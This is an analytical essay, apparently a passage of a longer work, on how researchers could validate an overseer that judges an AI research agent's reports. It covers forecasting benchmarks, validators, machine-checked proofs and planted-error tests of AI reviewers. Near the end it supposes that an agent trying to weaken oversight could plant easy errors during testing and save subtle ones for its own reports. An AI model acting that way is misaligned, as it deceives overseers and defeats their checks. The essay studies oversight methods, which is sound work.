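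Irving and Askell point to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that majority voting can make weakly good judgments strong and weakly bad ones worse. If 101 judges vote independently on yes-or-no questions, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when each is right 40%. A typical vote splits about 60 to 40 in both cases, so an observer without the answers could not tell the good panel from the bad one.

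Debate might help, because an honest debater can point out a bias to a judge who is willing to correct it. But a judge who welcomes arguments that confirm the bias could end up further from the truth. Irving and Askell suspect that debate improves the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens the verdicts of those below it, and they don't know which side people are on. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. That could work for known biases but offers little protection against those nobody has noticed.

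### What could researchers observe?

Nobody can produce an idealised judgment to measure an overseer against, so the idea is useful for validation only if something observable tracks that judgment. The natural candidate is how real verdicts change as judges get more time, information or help. For example, Irving and Askell suggest comparing a judge's verdicts with those of people who have more time to think. They see this as a possible way to pick out good judges, but add that researchers would still need known answers to find out whether it works.

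A test of convergence would also have to vary the judges' starting points. Suppose researchers give judges three claims from the research agent's report. Half read the case for each claim first, and half read the case against it first. The invented figures below show the share of judges who accept each claim after an hour, a day and a week.

| Claim | Case for it first | Case against it first |
|---|---|---|
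| A | 70%, 85%, 92% | 30%, 70%, 91% |
| B | 70%, 80%, 95% | 30%, 15%, 5% |
| C | 70%, 45%, 65% | 30%, 60%, 40% |

For claim A, the order of reading stops mattering. For claim B, each group becomes nearly unanimous, but the groups reach opposite verdicts. For claim C, opinion hasn't settled. Researchers who had tested only the first group would have thought claim B the most secure of the three. If claim B concerns a training method, one of the groups must be converging on the wrong answer, but if it concerns an acceptable risk, there may be no single idealised verdict.

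Even the pattern for claim A is limited evidence, because a week is not unlimited time. If the flaw in an argument takes a year to find, verdicts could stay steady for months and then reverse. In an obfuscated argument, where neither debater can feasibly find the flaw, the verdicts might never reverse.

Irving and Askell note that a system trained on human feedback may have no standard of truth apart from the answers people say are best. If judges converge after talking to such a system, they may have learned something, or it may simply have persuaded them. Researchers could at least test whether the verdict depends on the assistant by giving separate groups of judges assistants from different developers.

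#### Experiments on slower and better-informed judgment

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) used the kind of data needed to test whether people settle on the right answer after long deliberation, but it had a different purpose. It aimed to train models to predict these slow judgments from many quick ones, made in perhaps 30 seconds or ten minutes, and a smaller number of slow ones. One example was judging whether a statement by the politician Mitt Romney was true.

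The time required is a serious obstacle. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a page by one of the organisations involved, says that a single slow judgment could take five hours. At that rate, a convergence test with 200 questions, two reading orders and five judges for each combination would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Five hours is also very little time to judge a report of several hundred pages.

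Irving and Askell describe informal debates that show how much a verdict can depend on what the judge can ask. In one, two experts argued about a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, with little interaction. The layperson sided with the lying expert because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest expert never noticed. In a later debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest expert.

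The later question has no proven answer, so being "honest" meant arguing for what both experts believed. The later debate is therefore a small example of judging where nobody can check the fact, with expert opinion used as ground truth. But the two debates differed in other ways besides the judge's freedom to ask questions, and Irving and Askell do not present them as real data.

Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment is a stronger reason for caution, because help from a model made participants more accurate on average but also left them almost certain of some wrong answers.

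For claims about training methods, researchers can estimate the size of this problem by running the convergence test on questions whose answers they know but the judges don't, and counting how often a settled verdict is correct. Buhl and colleagues propose a similar comparison for human judgment in fields such as mathematics, but warn that the result may not carry over to questions without checkable answers. For the claim that a risk is acceptable, researchers have no correct answers to compare verdicts against, even in a practice set, unless people first agree on what those answers are. Researchers could at most observe that groups with different starting points keep reaching the same verdict.

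## What can be learned from questions whose answers arrive later?

Later events will show whether some claims in the research agent's report are correct, such as its prediction of next year's laboratory measurement. The overseer's verdicts on these claims can then be scored without idealised judges, even if nobody understands the report.

Researchers can choose claims that should resolve by a known date and write down in advance what will count as true. The overseer accepts or rejects each claim, or gives a probability that it is true, and the researchers store its answers where nobody can change them. As results come in, they count the right and wrong verdicts for rejected claims as well as accepted ones. For probabilities they can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An answer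 of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim turns out true and 0.64 if it turns out false. Lower is better, and an overseer that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The wait for an answer may be long, but researchers can shorten it by testing a model on results published after its training data ends. For example, they can show a model whose training data ends in March the methods of an experiment whose results appeared in June, and ask what the experiment found. Published results are a selected sample, though, because journals prefer experiments that found an effect. An overseer that always predicts an effect may therefore do well without judging the experiment.

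Answers can also leak when a system is tested on questions that have already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasters, discusses a system that scored 0.108 on such questions, against 0.111 for expert human forecasters. The system's developers acknowledged that some of its web searches might have returned the answers, though they measured this in only 1.65% of search results. They also tested it on 64 questions that were still open, but said these were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

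People who know the answers can also keep them secret until AI systems have responded. The organisers of First Proof set ten research problems in mathematics and encrypted their solutions until the AI systems' attempts were in. Scientific American reports that experts were questioning some credible-looking attempts almost as soon as the organisers revealed the answers. But vetting the attempts would still take days, because having one correct proof does not show whether a different one is correct.

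Open problems are another source of later answers, provided they really are open. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had in fact found solutions already in print. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database that listed the problems, explained that "open" meant only that he knew of no solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. An overseer that accepted those solutions might have judged them well, or it might have seen them before.

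### How well do AI systems forecast?

Researchers have used this method most in forecasting. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects questions about future events and scores people and AI systems as the answers come in. Some questions are generated automatically from data such as economic statistics and share prices. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more often concern one-off events. The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

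AI systems have improved quickly by this measure. In spring 2026 the superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017 Brier points, a gap that the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equates to about a year of progress. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

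"Statistically indistinguishable" is weaker than "equally good", since it can also mean that the data are too limited to show a difference. The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, on different questions from those the newest models answered, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also says that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

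*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a problem that matters more for overseers. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question, so a forecaster can do well by copying it. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

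ForecastBench shows that people can score verdicts on questions that nobody could answer at the time, and that AI systems are now good at some of these questions. It is much weaker evidence of how well the same systems would judge a technical argument that nobody else has assessed, because a new claim in the research agent's report has no market price to copy.

### From an exam to unsolved questions

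A closer test would record verdicts on answers to hard questions and then have experts check them. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) did something like this in *UQ*. They started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites, where users answer each other's questions on subjects from mathematics to science fiction. They dropped questions that were less than two years old or had attracted little interest, used language models to discard vague or easy ones, and had people review the rest, which left 500 questions.

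Because there was no answer key, arrangements of language models called validators decided which AI answers deserved an expert's time. The main validator used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in three stages. First, o3 inferred the question from the answer and compared it with the real question. Then it looked for errors of fact and logic, and finally it judged whether the answer was correct and complete. It did each stage three times, and an answer had to pass all nine checks.

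Nie and colleagues designed and compared validators on a surrogate task made up of 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test with known answers.

| Validator | Share of correct answers accepted | Precision of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with one simple prompt | 78% | 21% |
| o3 in three stages, three checks each | 34% | 31% |
| o3 in three stages, five checks each | 25% | 26% |
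| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in three stages, both must accept | 25% | 40% |

More checks did not reliably help. With five checks per stage instead of three, validators rejected more correct answers, and the answers they did accept were less reliably correct. The three-stage o3 validator gave the right verdict on 82% of answers, but rejecting every answer would have been right 87% of the time, because only 13% of the answers were correct.

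Nie and colleagues then ran the three-stage o3 validator on eight models' answers to the unsolved questions. It accepted at least one answer to 144 of the 500. Experts, including some of the original askers, checked answers to 91 of these questions and found a correct one for 10. Precision was therefore about 11%, compared with 31% on the exam, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

#### Did the validator get worse?

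Not necessarily. On the exam, it accepted 34% of the correct answers and about 11% of the wrong ones, so each acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about three. The share of correct answers before validation was 13%, which is odds of 0.13 to 0.87:

(0.13 / 0.87) × 3 ≈ 0.45, or a precision of 31%

On the unsolved questions, 10 right and 81 wrong are odds of about 0.12. If the validator's two error rates were the same as before, the odds before validation must have been a third of that, about 0.04, which means that roughly 4% of the answers were correct:

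(0.04 / 0.96) × 3 ≈ 0.125, or a precision of 11%

A fall from 13% to about 4% in the share of correct answers would therefore explain the whole drop. That is plausible, since people had left these questions unanswered for years. A small side experiment offers some evidence for it. Reviewers checked four models' answers to 25 of the unsolved questions, including answers the validator had rejected, and found one correct answer out of 100. But the reviewers were also assessing the validator's reasoning, which may have influenced them, and the validator rarely accepted answers from two of the models.

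Another possible explanation is that the checked answers lean towards wrong ones, as Nie and colleagues warn, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. Experts did not settle 53 of the 144 questions. Precision by question would be 44% if all 53 had a correct accepted answer and 7% if none did.

The validator may also have become worse at detecting errors. Many of the wrong answers cited works that do not exist, and the validator did not detect this. If invented references were more common in answers to Stack Exchange questions than in answers to the exam, its detection rate would have fallen. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to take a random sample of both accepted and rejected answers and determine whether each is correct.

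The models date from 2025, so we can infer little about today's validators from the percentages, but the arithmetic still applies. Someone who had told users the validator's precision was 31%, as measured on the exam, would have overstated it almost threefold, even if the validator worked exactly as well as before.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release is a much larger collection of claims whose answers are still arriving. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model produced the manuscripts, which form 372 families of related results, after being given roughly 4,000 problems. If an overseer had recorded a verdict on each manuscript on the day of publication, how many of those verdicts could we score now?

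Lean had already checked a formal version of about 42% of the main results. The others depend on readers to check them. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. Those are the results that worry Andrew Sutherland.

The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew would count as wrong, but together they are worth little more than one independent test. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. An overseer that missed this error would therefore have three wrong verdicts from one mistake. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits experts.

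Reviewers have since found more mistakes in OpenAI's mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. The tool's developers seem to have written this account, and the eleven preprints may not belong to October's release.

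An overseer that accepted all of these eleven was wrong every time if "correct" means that the argument is sound as written, but right every time if it means that the main result is true. Researchers have to choose the standard before the outcomes arrive, or they can make almost any overseer look good. They also have to score the version that the overseer saw, which OpenAI makes possible by keeping earlier versions public when it corrects a manuscript.

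Some manuscripts may stay unresolved because hardly anyone can read them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who gave up on a paper about one of his favourite problems. The mathematician also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its reply described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". Early verdicts like this could be scored later if someone works out whether the result is correct.

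#### What does a machine-checked proof settle?

Lean provides the most reliable outcomes in this collection, but all of them confirm the result being checked. If the formal statement is faithful, only a correct result can get a Lean proof, but a failed attempt to produce one doesn't show that the result is wrong. An overseer that accepted everything would therefore get a perfect score if researchers scored it only on the results that Lean has settled in favour of a manuscript. Conjectures are better test material when the overseer has to say whether they are true or false, because Lean can check a disproof as well as a proof.

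The release also shows that a formal statement can differ from the written claim. One manuscript concerns two-dimensional objects of a certain kind, but its Lean version omits the requirement that they be two-dimensional, as *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out and OpenAI's own documentation acknowledges. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the Lean code often assumes stronger bounds than the written proof does. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, Hindustan Times reports. An overseer that accepted the theorem was then probably right, but the Lean check has not established whether it should have accepted the paper's argument.

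Such mismatches are not rare. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an AI system that translates research papers into Lean. All its projects passed Lean's check, but experts judged only 473 of 494 items, about 96%, faithful to the source. People make these mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that after people had translated and reviewed 50 theorem statements, AI audits found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the audits found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

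The Yang–Mills proof shows how much can depend on exactly which statement is proved. The committee of physicists has released the Lean code but not the written proof. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a polemical blog post, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, OpenAI's announcement could be misleading even if the proof has no errors.

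Even so, Lean reduces what people have to check. The computer checks the proof steps, so people can read only the main statement and the definitions it depends on. In a large project on Brownian motion, the main theorem depended on 227 items, and a tool described in *LeanReviewBench* picked out 14 for people to compare with the intended mathematics.

### Outcomes that never arrive

An overseer's verdict often determines whether anyone finds out if it was right. People use accepted reports and may discover mistakes in them, but they usually put rejected ones aside. Banks have a similar problem, since they learn whether approved borrowers repay but not whether rejected applicants would have.

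Suppose an overseer receives 1,000 reports and accepts 100, of which 60 turn out to be correct. Its precision is 60%, but its false-alarm rate, the share of correct reports it rejects, can't be calculated from these records because nobody followed up the 900 rejected reports. If 20 of those were correct, the overseer rejected 20 of 80 correct reports, or 25%, and if 240 were correct, it rejected 240 of 300, or 80%.

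Researchers can fix this by following up on a random sample of the rejected reports. If they settle 90 of the 900 and find six correct, they can estimate that about 60 of all the rejected reports were correct, which puts the false-alarm rate near 50%. The sample has to be random because reviewers who pick the most promising-looking reports will probably overestimate how many were correct. Following up also costs money, and it may be unsafe when the overseer rejected a report because acting on it looked dangerous.

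A lack of complaints does not show that an accepted report is correct. If it did, OpenAI's release would have had an error rate of 0.4% after the company withdrew three manuscripts. That conclusion would be absurd, because few people had read the hundreds of papers in the release.

#### Answers that arrive too early

Claims that resolve quickly are not a fair sample of all claims. A sign error can be found within a day, while a subtle gap in a long proof may take years to find. The errors known in the first months will therefore be mostly easy ones, which an overseer is also more likely to have caught. Its detection rate on them will probably be higher than its rate on all errors.

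ForecastBench has a version of this problem. Its preliminary leaderboard ranks a new system once 225 of its automatically generated questions have resolved, typically about ten days after it enters. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters. By April, three had fallen back as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's own analysis suggests the early rankings are fairly stable. But even a stable ranking on next week's share prices would be weak evidence of how well a system judges claims that take five years to settle.

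The research agent's report will have the same bias. Its short-term predictions will mostly be about things laboratories already measure. Its central claim, perhaps about how a new kind of AI system behaves after long use, will resolve last. Until then, researchers can check whether the overseer's forecasts contradict one another, but this check can't show which forecasts are right.

### How many resolved verdicts are enough?

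Suppose one overseer is right 90% of the time and another 85%. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If each overseer judges its own set of items, the number of resolved items needed for each is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance threshold and the 80% chance. The middle term measures how much the results vary by luck, and 0.05 is the difference to be detected. Because the formula squares that difference, halving it roughly quadruples the number of items.

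Giving both overseers the same items can reduce the number needed to compare them. Only items that one gets right and the other gets wrong then count towards the comparison. If these make up 9% of the total, about 280 items are enough. If the overseers' mistakes are independent, using the same items barely reduces the number needed.

Only wrong outputs count when comparing detection rates. To distinguish an overseer that catches 90% of errors from one that catches 85%, researchers need about 680 wrong outputs for each, which means settling about 6,800 outputs if one in ten is wrong. The number could be higher still because claims from the same report may be right or wrong together, as with the three withdrawn manuscripts. ForecastBench can collect this many outcomes because data sources settle its questions automatically. Doing the same for reports of several hundred pages would be a huge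 undertaking.

The overseer may also have changed by the time enough claims have resolved to score it. If its developers replace the underlying model every few months, a score that took two years to collect describes a system that nobody uses any more. They could keep the old overseer as a reference and run new ones on the same resolved claims, but they would have to make sure the answers were not in the new models' training data.

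Leike's worry about letting an agent act to see whether it does harm also applies here. If the overseer accepts a false report that a training method cannot produce a model that hides its intentions, people may find out only when such a model causes damage. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such acceptances are wrong, a developer would need a random sample of 299 that all turned out to be correct. When an error could be catastrophic, nobody should collect that record by acting on the reports and waiting for the results.

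## How well do planted errors measure an overseer's detection rate?

Researchers can test an overseer by planting errors, without waiting for real ones to come to light or acting on a dangerous report to see whether the overseer would have caught it. They take work they believe to be sound, insert a known flaw into some copies, and give the overseer both altered and untouched copies without saying which is which. The share of altered copies it rejects estimates its detection rate, and the share of untouched copies it rejects estimates its false-alarm rate.

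For the research agent, a laboratory might start with 200 older reports whose results other groups have since reproduced. It alters half of them, for instance by reversing an inequality in a proof or deleting a condition that the simulation depends on. Suppose the overseer rejects 80 of the altered reports and 15 of the untouched ones. Its false-alarm rate is 15%. Its detection rate on the planted flaws is probably about 76% rather than 80%, because it would have rejected about 15 of the altered reports anyway, and it rejected 65 of the other 85. The laboratory can check this estimate by reading the overseer's reasons and counting a rejection as a detection only when the overseer identifies the planted flaw.

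Planting errors to measure detection began in software testing. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills of IBM proposed seeding a program with known bugs and using the share that testers found to estimate how many of the original bugs remained. Journals have tested their reviewers in a similar way, and *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao et al., 2025) cites controlled studies in which experts missed major errors and still recommended acceptance. OpenAI also used planted bugs for training in 2024, when it trained CriticGPT, a model that criticises code, partly on programs into which people had deliberately inserted bugs.

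### What current reviewers catch

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and to two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, the commercial tool Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

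All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which are hard to notice because every remaining sentence may be true. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions, along with their disclosure about preregistration. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

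Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody has checked how many were right. The systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more, so some of their advantage may come from being less selective.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used untouched copies of 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, along with three altered copies of each. Each altered copy contained one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one more general error, such as a mismatch between methods and results. The errors came in three grades. A subtle numerical error might be an abstract and a main text that disagree in the second decimal place, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. There were 357 errors in all.

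The table shows the share of errors caught by two of the twelve systems they tested. One is GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, and the other is Skepthical, their own reviewer, which looks up cited papers and runs calculations.

| Type of error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18% | 58% | 47% | 53% |
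| Numbers | 80% | 91% | 80% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 91% | 74% | 78% |
| General | 73% | 84% | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61% | 81% | 71% | 77% |

With the same instructions, GPT-5.5's detection rate for citation errors was three times as high in machine learning as in astrophysics. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models recall the machine learning literature better, and that more of the errors planted there took only general knowledge of the field to catch. A detection rate therefore depends on both the reviewer and the set of errors. If the research agent's report opens up a new field, the reviewer will have no literature to recall.

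#### Finding an error and rejecting a report

These studies measure the share of *errors* that a reviewer finds, whereas an overseer's detection rate is the share of wrong *reports* that it rejects. The two rates can differ widely. If a report contains three serious errors and the overseer has an independent 71% chance of finding each, it finds at least one 98% of the time.

Most systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested had a false-positive rate below 10%, but this was the share of a system's criticisms that were clearly false, not the share of papers without planted errors that it would have rejected. Skepthical made 106 criticisms of the 15 untouched astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and fewer than 3% were clearly false. An overseer that rejected every paper it criticized would probably reject nearly all of these papers. It therefore needs a rule for which errors are serious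 enough to justify rejection, and researchers have to test that rule too.

An overseer can also identify an error but leave it out of its verdict. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that found 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, one per paper. It had identified some of the others in its working log but left them out of the final review.

#### Human experts

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports both error rates for people. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on various qualities. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and said how much they agreed. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

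People checking an AI judge's scores for short videos disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. The errors were in the AI's verdicts and not in the videos, so this tested how well people supervise a judge. That is part of what an overseer of the research agent would have to do, although a single score for a short video is much easier to check than a verdict on several hundred pages.

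### Estimating the errors that remain

Mills's calculation is simple. Suppose a reviewer catches 71% of planted errors and also finds 30 genuine ones, which people have confirmed. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, those 30 are 71% of the total:

total genuine errors ≈ 30 / 0.71 ≈ 42

That leaves about 12 errors undiscovered. If the 71% comes from a random sample of 100 planted errors, the reviewer's true detection rate on such errors could plausibly be between 61% and 79%, so the estimated total would range only from 38 to 49.

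Now suppose that genuine errors are half as likely to be caught as planted ones. The reviewer catches 35.5% of them, so the total is 30 / 0.355, or about 85, and about 55 are still undiscovered. The reviewer's record is the same in both cases, with 71 planted errors caught and 30 genuine ones found. Planting another thousand errors of the same kind would make the 71% estimate more precise but would not show whether the rate for genuine errors is half as high.

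Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, collected the figures needed for a real estimate. They built a checker from GPT-5 and tested it on copies of five papers that they had co-authored, in which they planted 90 mistakes. It caught 60%. They then ran it on 2,500 published AI papers, where it flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. People examined 316 of its flags and confirmed 263, or 83%. Combining these figures gives

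4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 genuine mistakes per paper

or 13 if genuine mistakes are half as easy to find. Even the lower figure is rough, because the 316 flags came only from papers in which the checker had reported something potentially substantive. Bianchi and colleagues themselves say only that the checker's count is probably conservative.

Estimating the detection rate separately for each type of error would help, since it varies so much by type. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the best reviewer caught 85% of flaws planted in the design or analysis of experiments but only 47% of small mathematical edits, which include sign errors like the one behind OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts. This reviewer's overall rate therefore depends on how many errors of each type the researchers planted.

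Litvak suggests dividing the number of errors found by the detection rate, so if reviewers catch only 10% of some type of error, each one they find counts as ten. As he points out, this doesn't work for types that no system catches. The correction then divides zero by zero, and a paper could contain any number of these errors.

#### When the overseer misses nothing

If an overseer catches all *n* planted errors, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate for such errors is below about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 planted errors and 1% for 300. The reasoning is the same as for random samples of accepted reports. An overseer that misses a share *m* of such errors has a (1 − *m*)ⁿ chance of catching all *n*, and that chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*.

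When correct work is rare, an overseer needs a detection rate of roughly 99%. Showing that it reaches this rate would take 300 planted errors with no misses. The best system in Litvak's test missed 29 out of 100. The 300 errors should also be spread over many reports, because an overseer that misunderstands one report may miss every error planted in it.

The bound applies only to errors of the kind the researchers planted. Suppose an overseer catches all 300 planted errors, but 5% of the real errors it will face are omissions that it never notices. Its overall miss rate could then be about 6%, although the test seemed to limit it to 1%.

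### Are planted errors like those of a stronger system?

Both the estimate and the bound depend on planted errors being about as hard to find as the ones a stronger system would make. There are several reasons to think planted errors are easier to find.

Planted errors may be easier to detect than genuine ones because the rest of the document was written around the correct version. If someone changes an assumption in a finished report, the later simulation results may no longer fit it, and a careful reader can notice the conflict. When an author makes a genuine mistake about the same assumption, the simulation, results and conclusion may all be built on it and so agree with one another. Xi and colleagues reduce this problem by letting a model change several passages to introduce a single error. Nguyen and colleagues, however, discard edits that look like typos, for instance because nothing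 later in the paper uses the altered value. This is a sensible way to make sure the flaw matters, but it also favours flaws that contradict something later in the paper.

Researchers also remove errors that nobody could confirm. Xi and colleagues require an error to be detectable from the paper's text alone. Dong and colleagues dropped eight of their 34 planted scores because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. Without such screening, a missed error might only mean that the question was unfair. But this screening would remove the errors that matter most in the research agent's report.

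The measured detection rate also depends on the kinds of errors the planter tends to produce. Nguyen and colleagues used one language model to plant errors and another to screen them. Their best reviewer, also built on a language model, caught 71.6% of the planted errors. They warn that models may plant the kinds of errors that models can detect, in which case this figure overstates how well the reviewer would do on the errors that experts care about.

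Researchers can also make planted errors harder to find. Xi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 plant errors that undermine a paper's main claims, then discarded those that the same model judged too easy or could find itself. Only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's passed this filter. GPT-5, the best of five models tested on the final set, found 39% of the errors, even with ten guesses per paper. Litvak's first set, by contrast, was too easy. The models caught nearly everything, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting text.

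These figures come from different models as well as different errors, and newer models would probably score higher on all of the sets. Still, a researcher can greatly influence the detection rate by revising the errors until the test seems hard enough. The rates are useful for comparing overseers on the same set, but much less useful for estimating how many of the research agent's errors an overseer would miss.

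#### Who could plant an error that nobody can find?

A person can plant an error that is too subtle for anyone else to find, because planting an error and finding it require different knowledge. Someone who changes one measurement in a table knows that the new value is wrong because they have seen the original, while a reader who has only the table may have no way to tell.

Xi and colleagues kept only the planted errors that a fresh copy of the planting model had failed to locate, even though it had been told that there was an error. These errors were not impossible to find, since GPT-5 later located 31% of its own on another attempt with more lenient scoring. They also seem to have been harder for other models to find. DeepSeek's model found 39% of Gemini's errors but only 28% of GPT-5's. Xi and colleagues can't tell whether GPT-5 is better at planting errors or discarded more of the easy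 ones.

A capable model can therefore probably plant errors that a weaker overseer would miss, but it is harder to confirm that they are errors. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 (82.5%) to be valid, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. If the whole set were like this sample and the reviewer had caught only valid errors, its measured detection rate of 71.6% would mean that it caught about 87% of the valid ones (71.6 / 82.5). If it had also flagged some of the invalid ones, the researchers would have counted false alarms as successes.

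If no specialist understands a report, nobody can confirm that a planted error is really an error. Changing a constant in a proof may leave the result true, because the new value still satisfies the bound the proof needs. The change may even correct a mistake in the original. The laboratory could ask the research agent which changes would break the report, but it would then have to trust the system it is trying to check. An agent acting to weaken oversight could plant obvious errors and save subtle ones, which are more likely to pass review, for its own reports.

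Formal mathematics offers a partial solution. If Lean accepts a proof of the original theorem and a disproof of the altered one, a laboratory could give the overseer only the prose versions and know which one is wrong. This would work only for the research agent's proofs.

### Was the original work sound?

A paper with no planted errors may still contain errors of its own. The checker built by Bianchi and colleagues flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of the 2,500 papers it checked, all of which had passed peer review. Most of the mistakes were minor, and some of the flags were wrong, but it would be hard to collect a large set of papers with no errors at all.

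Unknown flaws in the untouched reports matter most for the false-alarm rate. Suppose an overseer rejects 30 of 100 untouched reports, and a closer look shows that 20 of those 30 had serious flaws nobody knew about. If the other 80 reports are sound, the overseer's false-alarm rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. Without the closer look, researchers would have counted the 20 correct rejections as false alarms and reported a rate of 30%.

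It is unclear how much this changes the results in practice. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) counted a criticism as correct only if it matched an error they already knew about, and 6% of the best model's criticisms passed. Bianchi and colleagues had people examine each flag instead, and 83% passed. The scoring rule may explain only part of this gap, because the studies used different models and papers, and Son and colleagues say their case studies suggest that the models seldom found genuine errors outside the list of known ones.

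Genuine flaws in a paper can also lower the measured detection rate. A reviewer limited to reporting ten problems can do its job well and still miss the planted one because it used some of the ten on genuine flaws. Xi and colleagues chose papers accepted at a major conference partly to reduce this risk.

### Using real errors

The most direct remedy is to replace planted errors with mistakes authors really made. Son and colleagues searched withdrawn papers and an online forum where readers report problems, and kept only errors the original authors had acknowledged. More than 27,000 reports pointed to a specific place in a paper, but further filtering, including a limit to recent papers, left only 91 errors in 83 papers. The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them. Models have improved since. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports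 that a single call to a model would have caught more than half of the errors in a subset limited to equations and proofs in mathematics and computer science.

These errors are realistic in that nobody designed them to be found, but the collection leaves out mistakes that no reader has caught or that the authors never admitted. It also consists mostly of human mistakes, and an AI research agent may make different kinds.

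Real errors may be more useful for measuring how far planted ones mislead. Researchers could take papers with known errors, plant errors of the same types in the corrected versions, and give a reviewer both the originals and the altered copies. If the reviewer catches 60% of the planted errors and 30% of the real ones, real errors of those types are about half as easy to find, and the earlier estimate of 85 is closer than 42. The ratio might differ for a stronger system's errors, but using a ratio measured on human papers would be better than assuming a ratio of one.

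The test should also resemble the overseer's actual job. Xi and colleagues mention an earlier study of 13 papers with hand-planted flaws, in which GPT-4 struggled when asked to review a paper but did better when asked specifically to look for errors. A detection rate measured by asking for errors would be too high for an overseer that is only asked to review. The number of errors per report also matters. Zubeldia and colleagues planted four errors in each altered copy and lacked the resources to test whether reviewers do as well when there is only one.

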